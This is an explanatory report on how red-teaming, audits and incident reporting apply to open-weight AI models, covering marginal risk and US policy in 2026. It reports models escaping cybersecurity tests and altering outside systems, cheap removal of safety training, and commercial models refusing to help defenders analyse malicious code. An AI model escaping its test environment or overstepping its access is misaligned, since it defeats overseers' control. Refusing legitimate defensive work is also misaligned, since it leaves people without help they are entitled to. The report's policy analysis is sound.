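# Red-teaming, public audits and incident reporting for open-weight AI models

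## Open-weight models and the three measures

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Well-known families include Qwen and Kimi, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, and Llama, from the American company Meta. Nobody can recall a copy once it is released, so governments, developers and researchers disagree about what should happen before and after release. The disagreement centres on three proposed measures: red-teaming by outside experts, audits that governments carry out or pay for, and incident reporting.

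### What a release contains

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A mid-sized model has billions of them, and some of the largest have more than a trillion. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files, the right software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

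A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, which is how most people use ChatGPT or Claude.

"Open source" is a loose term for open-weight models, though people often use it. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. People who download such a model can therefore run and alter it, but cannot retrain it from scratch or see what went into it. The guide treats openness as a spectrum and counts a release as "open" even if only the weights are published.

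Z.AI develops models and so has a stake in the matter, but the benefits the guide lists are fairly concrete. A hospital can run a model on its own premises, so patient records never leave the building. Researchers can study the inside of a model, which a paid service does not let them do. Speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026 in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. An experimental OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

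### Who stands between developer and user

A closed model reaches users either directly from its developer or through a company that has built an application on the developer's service. An open-weight model can pass through several more parties before it reaches users.

Modifiers change the weights. They may train the model further on medical or legal text, shrink it to fit a laptop, or merge it with another model. They often publish the result, called a derivative, and other people may make further derivatives from it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face store the files and offer them for download. Cloud providers rent out the computers that run large models, and some also sell access to an open model as a ready-made service. Application builders write the software around the model, including its standing instructions, its access to files or the web, and its permission to run code.

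This surrounding software matters a good deal for safety. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, sees much of the danger there because the software can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". A developer who publishes weights does not know what that system will be. The same person may also download the files, change them and run them on a private machine, in which case there is no intermediary after the download.

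### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model holds four powers that publication removes.

Monitoring is the first thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. The company behind a closed service can log requests and look for patterns, such as one customer asking hundreds of questions about the same industrial control system. Copies running on other people's machines send nothing back to the developer. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer trace a particular misuse to its source.

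A developer who cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model also loses the power to ban a user. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can hardly enforce it without seeing breaches.

A third loss is the ability to force updates. When the operator of a closed service fixes a flaw, every customer gets the repaired version at once. A repaired open model reaches only those who choose to install it, and if hundreds of derivatives were built on the flawed original, they have the flaw too. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because deleting the official download page leaves every existing copy in place. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

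Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop it from giving harmful help. Filters and user monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and people who hold the weights can remove the refusals trained into the model. Some people weaken those refusals by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

Some control over open-weight models remains after release. A hosting platform can take down a derivative, and a cloud provider can close an account. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes so much computing power and skill. Some of those actors will have to rent machines. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control on publication but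 governments can still act at the right chokepoints. Developers of closed models also have limited visibility, since a company that sees every request may still know little about what a customer does with the answers.

### Red-teaming, audits and incident reports

A hypothetical release shows how the three measures differ. A company called Alder has trained a model and plans to publish its weights on 1 June.

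In April, Alder gives a dozen outside security specialists and biologists early access to its model. They spend three weeks trying to make it do harm or fail. This is external red-teaming, an open-ended search by experts outside the developer for dangerous abilities or failures, with no pass mark. They test the model as Alder means to publish it. They also do worst-case testing, which means testing it with its safeguards disabled, because some users will run it that way. If they discover that the model can guide a beginner through breaking into a common type of water-pump controller, Alder can still retrain it, postpone the release, or offer it only as a closed service.

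An audit is an independent check of a model, or of its developer's claims and practices, against a stated standard. Alder says that its model scores below a certain level on a test of hacking skill, and that it fixed everything the red team found. In May an auditor reruns the test, reads the red team's notes and Alder's records, and reports whether both claims are true. An audit is government-funded if a public body does the work or pays others to do it. An audit can also take place after 1 June, when anyone with the skill and the computers can test the published weights without asking Alder. Outsiders can never do this with a closed model. An audit of Alder's internal records would still need Alder's consent or a legal power to demand them.

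In September a water company discovers an intruder in its network, and its investigators find a derivative of Alder's model on a computer the intruder used. This is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If a firewall had stopped the intruder, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm. The water company reports the incident to whichever body collects such reports, and that body can warn other utilities and tell Alder. A student who noticed the weakness in July, before anyone exploited it, could have sent in a flaw report, which describes a weakness whether or not it has led to harm.

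By September, Alder has fewer choices. It can publish a repaired version and leave the dangerous ability out of its next model, but the intruder keeps the old files. The report exists only because the investigators happened to find the model on the intruder's computer; Alder had no logs to check. Incident reports can still protect other victims and inform decisions about later releases, but they cannot undo this release, which is why so much of the argument concerns the weeks before publication.

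### Marginal risk

Alder's red team found that the model could help a beginner attack a pump controller. Whether that should hold up the release depends partly on what the beginner could do without it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Say that beginners using search engines, manuals and older open models complete 30 of 100 test tasks, and that beginners who also have Alder's model complete 34. The figure that counts is the difference of 4, and a headline about 34 would mislead. (Test scores are only a stand-in for harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how well their targets defend themselves.)

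People disagree about what belongs in the second term of the subtraction. A closed model on the market might help the same beginners complete 60 tasks if it answered everything, but its developer filters requests and bans abusers, so in practice it may add little for an attacker. Alder's model appears to add nothing if the closed model is counted at full strength, and 4 tasks if it is left out. Small increases can also accumulate without any single release looking alarming. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that adds 4 tasks to the last one's total, beginners end up able to complete 70. And a developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model next month may put the marginal risk of its own release at close to zero, and the rival may do the same.

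Marginal risk covers only harm, so a decision about release also has to weigh the benefits. Tse and colleagues cite the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

### The executive order of June 2026

The dispute intensified in the United States when the federal government set up a program for testing advanced models before release and then, by all accounts, excluded open models.

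President Donald Trump planned to sign an order at an Oval Office event with technology executives on 21 May. He cancelled because he disliked the text, according to PBS, and told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without ceremony. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that some participants had wanted compulsory testing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI chief, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing window of 30 days.

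*Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, has three provisions that bear on model releases. Officials were to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Within 60 days, officials were also to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". That section of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

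The scheme is narrow when compared with the three measures. The government funds testing for one kind of danger, against a standard the public cannot read, and there is no duty to report incidents. The text does not mention open-weight models, either to include or to exempt them. Its sequence of government first, partners next and everyone else later suits a company that controls access to its model. A developer of open weights could follow that sequence only until it publishes the weights.

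The exemption was part of the framework that officials showed to companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), reported the same day that the document defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Several people briefed on the meetings also said the document included a statement that it did not restrict open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August. The White House did not publish the framework, and a source told Fortune (2026) that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

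Fortune reported that some observers thought the exemption would favour companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Others saw little point in including open models, since the strongest come from China and the scheme depends on goodwill towards Washington. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

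The exemption soon looked provisional. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that officials at the meeting had said that including open models was under consideration. Eight days later the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), relayed a WIRED report that a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they matched the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials worried that the exemption might hurt open models, because businesses could avoid a cheaper open model that lacked the government's approval. The same officials conceded that a compulsory test of up to 30 days could slow development.

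The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether its coverage had changed. Lobbying continued, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

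### Where the two main views part

Some people argue that outsiders should examine the most capable open models before anyone can download them, because after publication the developer can no longer act on many of the findings. Others argue that governments should exempt open models from compulsory review, because thousands of people can already inspect them and a rule that binds American developers will not stop someone elsewhere from publishing an equivalent. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this last argument to Hall and also questioned whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems.

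Tse and colleagues take a middle position. They want developers to set more cautious limits for open releases than for closed ones, but only for models near the frontier, and would leave other open models alone. Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how large the marginal risk is, which depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. They also disagree about whether a few weeks of red-teaming can reveal how a model will behave after others modify it, and whether anyone would notice harm done with a downloaded copy. The rest of the disagreement is about power and money: who should audit, who should pay, whether state and European laws can reach a developer abroad, and whether a bad result should lead to a delay, a staged release, or no release.

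## The case for outside review before a model's weights are released

People who want outside review of open models before release start from the undisputed fact that a developer cannot take published weights back. Users can modify these models arbitrarily, run them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, as Casper points out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

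### Why the check has to come first

The developer of a closed model can fix a mistake after release. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical company whose model could help beginners attack water pumps, sells it only as a closed service, and that the red team misses the problem. Alder can still correct the error a month later. If it publishes the weights instead, the check before release is close to its only chance to do so. Supporters of early review conclude that this check should be harder to pass than the one for a closed model of equal ability, because a mistake would do more harm.

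Open models have also come close to closed ones in some dangerous subjects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model the company released in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about practical biology that could matter to a weapon maker.

An evaluation covers only the weights tested. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the result does not carry over to derivatives. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A model that passes in May may have dozens of derivatives by July that would fail, and nobody has to test them before people use them. Toh and Jain want reviewers to consider all later versions of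 a model.

The developer alone usually decides whether a model is safe to publish. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI made that decision for gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release for more tests, trained a copy of the model to carry out malicious tasks, judged that this copy was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

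OpenAI seems to have been the exception. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation standards the researchers had proposed. Only one family met all four, and most met none. No law required developers to meet these standards, so the count measures how far practice falls short of the researchers' proposal.

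### Why the danger threshold is lower for open models

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI contains the fullest argument for treating open models more strictly. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions.

The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs, including any oversight there. A closed model runs under its developer's rules, while an open one may run in a hospital, a bank or a private home.

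The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on published tricks and don't modify the model, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources matching those of the model's developer. Releasing the weights gives all of them access at once. Less skilled users can also benefit from the work of more capable actors, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for anyone to download.

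Enabling capability is what a model can do without additional safeguards. An assessor can judge a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring in place. For an open model, the assessor has to consider what a well-resourced group could make the model do by training it further.

Societal resilience is how well a society withstands and recovers from the harm. It improves, for example, when companies patch their software quickly or when firms that make custom DNA screen customers' orders. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb.

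The framework calls for an overall judgement and offers no formula, but a simple one shows why the threshold falls:

successful attacks = people who try × share who get past the controls × share of those who succeed

Suppose 1,000 people try to use Alder's model to attack pump controllers, and the model is capable enough for 3 in 100 to succeed if nothing stops them. If Alder keeps the model closed and its filters and bans stop 90% of these people, 100 get through and 3 succeed. If Alder publishes the weights, those safeguards stop no one and 30 succeed. If the water industry can cope with at most 3 successful attacks, Alder can publish the weights only if no more than 3 in 1,000 people would succeed with the model, a tenth of the rate it could accept for a closed model.

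That factor of ten comes entirely from the assumption about filters. If filters stopped only half the attackers, the open threshold would be half the closed one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed models can tolerate a higher threshold only if their developers' controls work, and that customers can sometimes train the refusals out of a hosted model. They also think the threshold for open models might rise if the community gets good at finding threats. Resilience is a further difficulty because a release reaches well-defended and poorly defended countries on the same day, and somebody has to decide which countries' resilience counts.

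### Zones and levels of scrutiny

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems through feedback channels |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection | Restricts or stages the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first |
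| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, where the developer of a closed model can check customers' identities, filter requests and watch for abuse. None of this works on a downloaded copy, so the framework relies on how the model is released. Z.AI says it took this approach with its GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, the company then widened access through an online service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

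The framework also bases the level of scrutiny on how close a model is to the frontier. An open model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and industry self-governance.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so the top level, taken literally, is currently empty. But Tse and colleagues also recommend giving auditors full access before release and call worst-case testing a necessary step, so they probably don't mean to exempt every model below that level from outside review.

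### Muse Spark, closed and open

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) responds to the American exemption for open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that any reason for the government to supervise the safety of closed models is equally a reason to supervise open ones, because ordinary use of either kind carries foreseeable risks and publishing the weights is a separate business decision.

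The main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that the company opened to outside developers on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular had let the model onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. By then, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the rigorous testing that version 1.1 received just because the public will be able to download it.

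Customers had been using Muse Spark 1.1 for almost four weeks when Meta disclosed the intrusion. Meta could still change or withdraw the model because it was hosted, but if the weights had been public, copies would already have spread.

MacCarthy asks only for equal treatment, but Meta's documents give a reason to go further. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* shows that the company tested that version for catastrophic risks under its own rules. For the original closed model, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged such risks acceptable partly because of "deployment safeguards". Such safeguards generally stay on the company's servers, so a favourable judgment that depends on them does not automatically apply to a version that people download.

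Meta went ahead with the release on 15 October, announcing it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the version MacCarthy had written about. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed and gave security as one of its reasons. Meta evidently has its own standard for which models it will publish and which it will only host, and supporters of outside review want someone else to check that standard.

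### Access in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free to download, and developers would not have to withdraw those already public. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without downloading its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

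Government institutes such as UK AISI would lead the work on thresholds and test methods. Özcan and colleagues want specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and infrastructure to work with them continuously. Two reports on AI and biological weapons show why this is needed. The American National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The research organisation RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both accepted that an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but their reports differed greatly in urgency. An institute without biologists might easily read only one of them.

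The proposal leaves the thresholds to later work. Its middle tier is also vulnerable to leaks, because researchers download a complete copy of the weights and a single leak would make a restricted release public. Toh and Jain propose a stricter top tier that allows no public downloads. Vetted organisations would use those models through a controlled system that records who did what and lets the operator revoke access.

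### Advice or a veto

Supporters of early review disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Some want reviewers to inform the release decision but let the developer make it. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, worked this way with its Inkling models in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists four outside organisations that had access before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company separately trained versions that complied with harmful requests, to see what they could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and went ahead.

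Review of this kind can be thorough, and it can change a developer's mind or give defenders time to prepare. But Thinking Machines worked out the test plan with organisations it had engaged, summarised their findings and made the release decision itself. The company admits it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next. Tse and colleagues also leave the decision to developers, and accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model.

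Others want an outside body to be able to stop a release. Özcan and colleagues write that a model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all". Toh and Jain propose that an independent evaluation body certify each model's tier. MacCarthy thinks reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. In the United States, such a power would raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

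A power to stop releases has fewer supporters than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten, a blog with close ties to the AI safety movement, reported in August 2026 that most safety organisations had quietly stayed neutral on open weights. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, had said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but the blog found this statement ambiguous.

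The blog essay expresses doubt that open weights will last but advises against fighting for restrictions now. It argues that governments are bad at preparing for disasters and quick to react to them, so the first serious AI-assisted hack or attack would bring restrictions that years of campaigning could not. This argument depends on the first harm being fairly small. The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that models could go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempts an attack. Restrictions passed after the first attack would also leave every published model in circulation, which is why supporters of early review want to act sooner.

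### Why supporters want all three measures

Tse and colleagues and Özcan and colleagues both combine outside testing and audits with a way to collect incident reports. Red-teamers can find dangers that are not on any checklist, but the developer often brings them in and may control how much of their work the public sees.

An auditor can check whether the developer's account is true if there is a standard to check it against. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have judged their own releases safe, but Özcan and colleagues observe that without a universal standard, "we can only take their word for it". An audit can also miss dangers that the standard's writers did not anticipate. Red-team findings are one way to keep the standard up to date.

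Incident reports matter on this view because a threshold set before release is partly a guess. If investigators kept finding derivatives of a green-zone model in real attacks, that would suggest the threshold was too high, and the next model should face a lower one. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the threshold periodically. Özcan and colleagues want national agencies to classify and analyse reports systematically to get early warning of new kinds of misuse. Toh and Jain would consider a model's incident history when setting the conditions of access.

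### Is it pointless to review safeguards that anyone can remove?

Critics question why a government should examine safeguards that a user can remove in minutes, since criminals would use a modified version of the model that reviewers approved.

There is strong evidence that safeguards can be removed. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. MacCarthy rejects the objection but gives an example that supports it, in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.

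MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness. Attackers can fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) or distil them (train a second model on their answers). If safeguards weren't worth building because they can be removed, nobody would build them into closed models either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restrictions on open models but supports MacCarthy on this point. It cites researchers who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to break the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20.

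The comparison has limits. Toh and Jain point out that a company that offers fine-tuning can detect such an attack and revoke the customer's access. Nobody can do that when the model is a file on a private computer. Distillation leaves the closed model's safeguards intact and gives the attacker an imitation, which may well be weaker.

MacCarthy's argument is stronger for ordinary use, because many people never modify a model. Tse and colleagues note that even add-on filters that anyone can switch off help to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give application builders a starting point. Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems even though no one had removed its safeguards. Reviewers can also find safeguards that already work badly before anyone tampers with them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study in which almost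 a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite the guardrails.

The reply fails against a determined attacker. A better reply, which MacCarthy does not use, is that reviewers can do worst-case testing, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. If a model stripped of its refusals adds little to what attackers already have, losing the refusals hardly matters. If it adds a lot, the developer learns of the danger while it can still respond, for instance by training a new version on data without the hazardous material. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences available, although a user can still supply the missing information by giving the model documents to read.

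Giving refusals little weight in a review puts open developers at a disadvantage, because some models that a company could safely host will fail as open releases. Toh and Jain would give a model with removable safeguards the narrowest access its tier permits, or move it up a tier until the developer supplies evidence of safety. Based on the Waterloo team's results, that rule would apply to all 21 models tested.

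## The case for leaving open models out of compulsory review

Opponents of compulsory review fear rules as sweeping as the one Toh and Jain propose. They object to a government making testing a condition of publishing weights, though few object to testing itself. Their arguments are separate enough that a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The industry letter of summer 2026

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American closed models. The launch prompted the industry to organise, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first version of the resulting letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was dated 24 July and had 25 signatories, including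 Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By August, Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed about 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Intel, Siemens and Spotify, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They support targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models but oppose sweeping limits on distillation, which they regard as a normal technique.

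The signatories don't mention compulsory testing, audits or incident reports in any of these requests. "Premature restrictions" might mean only a ban, or it might include a 30-day test, and the vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. The signatories favour red-teaming and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is the closest they come to a position on review, and it is hard to reconcile with their admission that modified versions of a released model are difficult to trace or reverse.

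Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and agreed with much of the letter. He wants compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He also disputes the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

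### Dependence on a few closed models

The signatories warn that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". Something similar had happened six weeks earlier, on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it had launched three days before. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The shutdown was brief, but every customer lost access at once, whereas a company running downloaded weights on its own machines could have kept using them.

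Closed models can also fail their users even while they are online. When American models refused to analyse an attack on Hugging Face's systems, its staff turned to a Chinese open model, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that some machines, such as search-and-rescue drones, cannot wait for a distant server to respond.

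These are good reasons to want capable open models, but weaker reasons to exempt them from testing, because a model that passes a test is just as independent of its developer as one that nobody tested.

The June order supports a different argument, about how governments use such powers. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past one of Fable's safeguards. Their method found several minor vulnerabilities that were already known and produced one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and pointed out that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, which is a marginal-risk argument. If officials will act against a model on evidence like this, opponents of compulsory review have some reason to fear how they would use a veto over releases. Compulsory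 review would also make every developer wait for a single agency, with whatever backlog it had, before releasing a model to the public.

### Marginal risk, from 2024 to now

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known academic source for the claim that most open releases add little danger. It presents a framework for assessing marginal risk and applies it to dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The researchers found that the added risk was low in some cases, but that there was generally too little research to tell. Studies had reached conflicting conclusions partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

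The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took a similar position in July 2024. Its report found insufficient evidence to conclude either that restrictions on weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore proposed ongoing monitoring, in which the government would collect evidence about specific risks, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and intervene if a threshold was crossed and the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. The agency argued that an early ban would cut off the research needed to judge the risks.

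The NTIA report, which supporters of an exemption often cite, only partly supports their case. NTIA also wanted the government to define a set of models that should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish as much of the results as possible. It kept licensing and outright restriction as options. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, so the monitoring policy it preferred to restriction did not yet exist.

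The politics have since moved towards openness. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) observes that the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models, a change of direction for the United States.

Changes in the technology have made monitoring harder. NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Restrictions work best within that period. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. A government that waits for evidence before drafting a rule has to finish both in that time, and drafting the voluntary American framework alone took two months.

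In biology, small gains from successive open releases seem to have accumulated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biology, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed about as well as it did. On that test, gpt-oss added almost nothing to what people could already download. But the best models, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

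The argument is also awkward for people who want strong open models, because if a developer may publish only what adds little to existing models, open models will always trail. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to holding open models back in this way, and warns of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay behind paywalls because of speculative risks.

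The marginal risk of most small open models is almost certainly low, because stronger models are already available. Near the frontier, marginal risk remains largely unmeasured. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, much the same gap that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will do later. Since someone has to test a model to learn what risk it adds, the lack of evidence is a poor objection to testing, though a fair one to a ban.

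### Costs that don't shrink with the developer

Much of the cost of a review is the same whoever pays it. Suppose a review costs $300,000. For a company that spent $300 million training a model, that is 0.1 per cent of the training cost. For a university group with a budget of $1 million, it is nearly a third of the budget, and a volunteer who publishes a derivative model for free would stop publishing. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that even the obligations that come with monitoring could be costly for smaller companies.

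Developers of open models also have less income to cover the cost. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites reports that some struggle to raise capital because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free.

This is a strong argument against reviewing every open model, but hardly anyone now proposes that. Amodei would exempt weaker models entirely, and Tse and colleagues would give them a simplified evaluation. The argument remains strong for small companies whose models do reach the frontier, and for people who modify such models. Requiring a separate review of every derivative would put the cost mainly on people with no budget for it, while exempting all derivatives would limit the review to the original model, which attackers can replace with a modified version.

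### Rules that stop at the border

If a national rule delays American open models, users can download a Chinese model the same day, because the rule binds only developers that obey American law. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), compares open models with Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet now runs on. On this view, later software will be built on the models that developers adopt now, and American restrictions would ensure that those models were foreign.

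Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's participation. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would be a victim too. Until there is such an agreement, a dangerous model from a country that doesn't require testing will be as easy to download as before.

A review would push more users to foreign models if it took longer or if those models escaped it. A test of a few weeks would be a modest handicap, given that Moonshot itself published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. An open-ended licensing process would do far more damage. The argument also assumes that an equivalent foreign model exists. When an American developer is about to publish the world's most capable open model, there is no equivalent, and a review would delay the release of a new ability.

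### Is openness its own audit?

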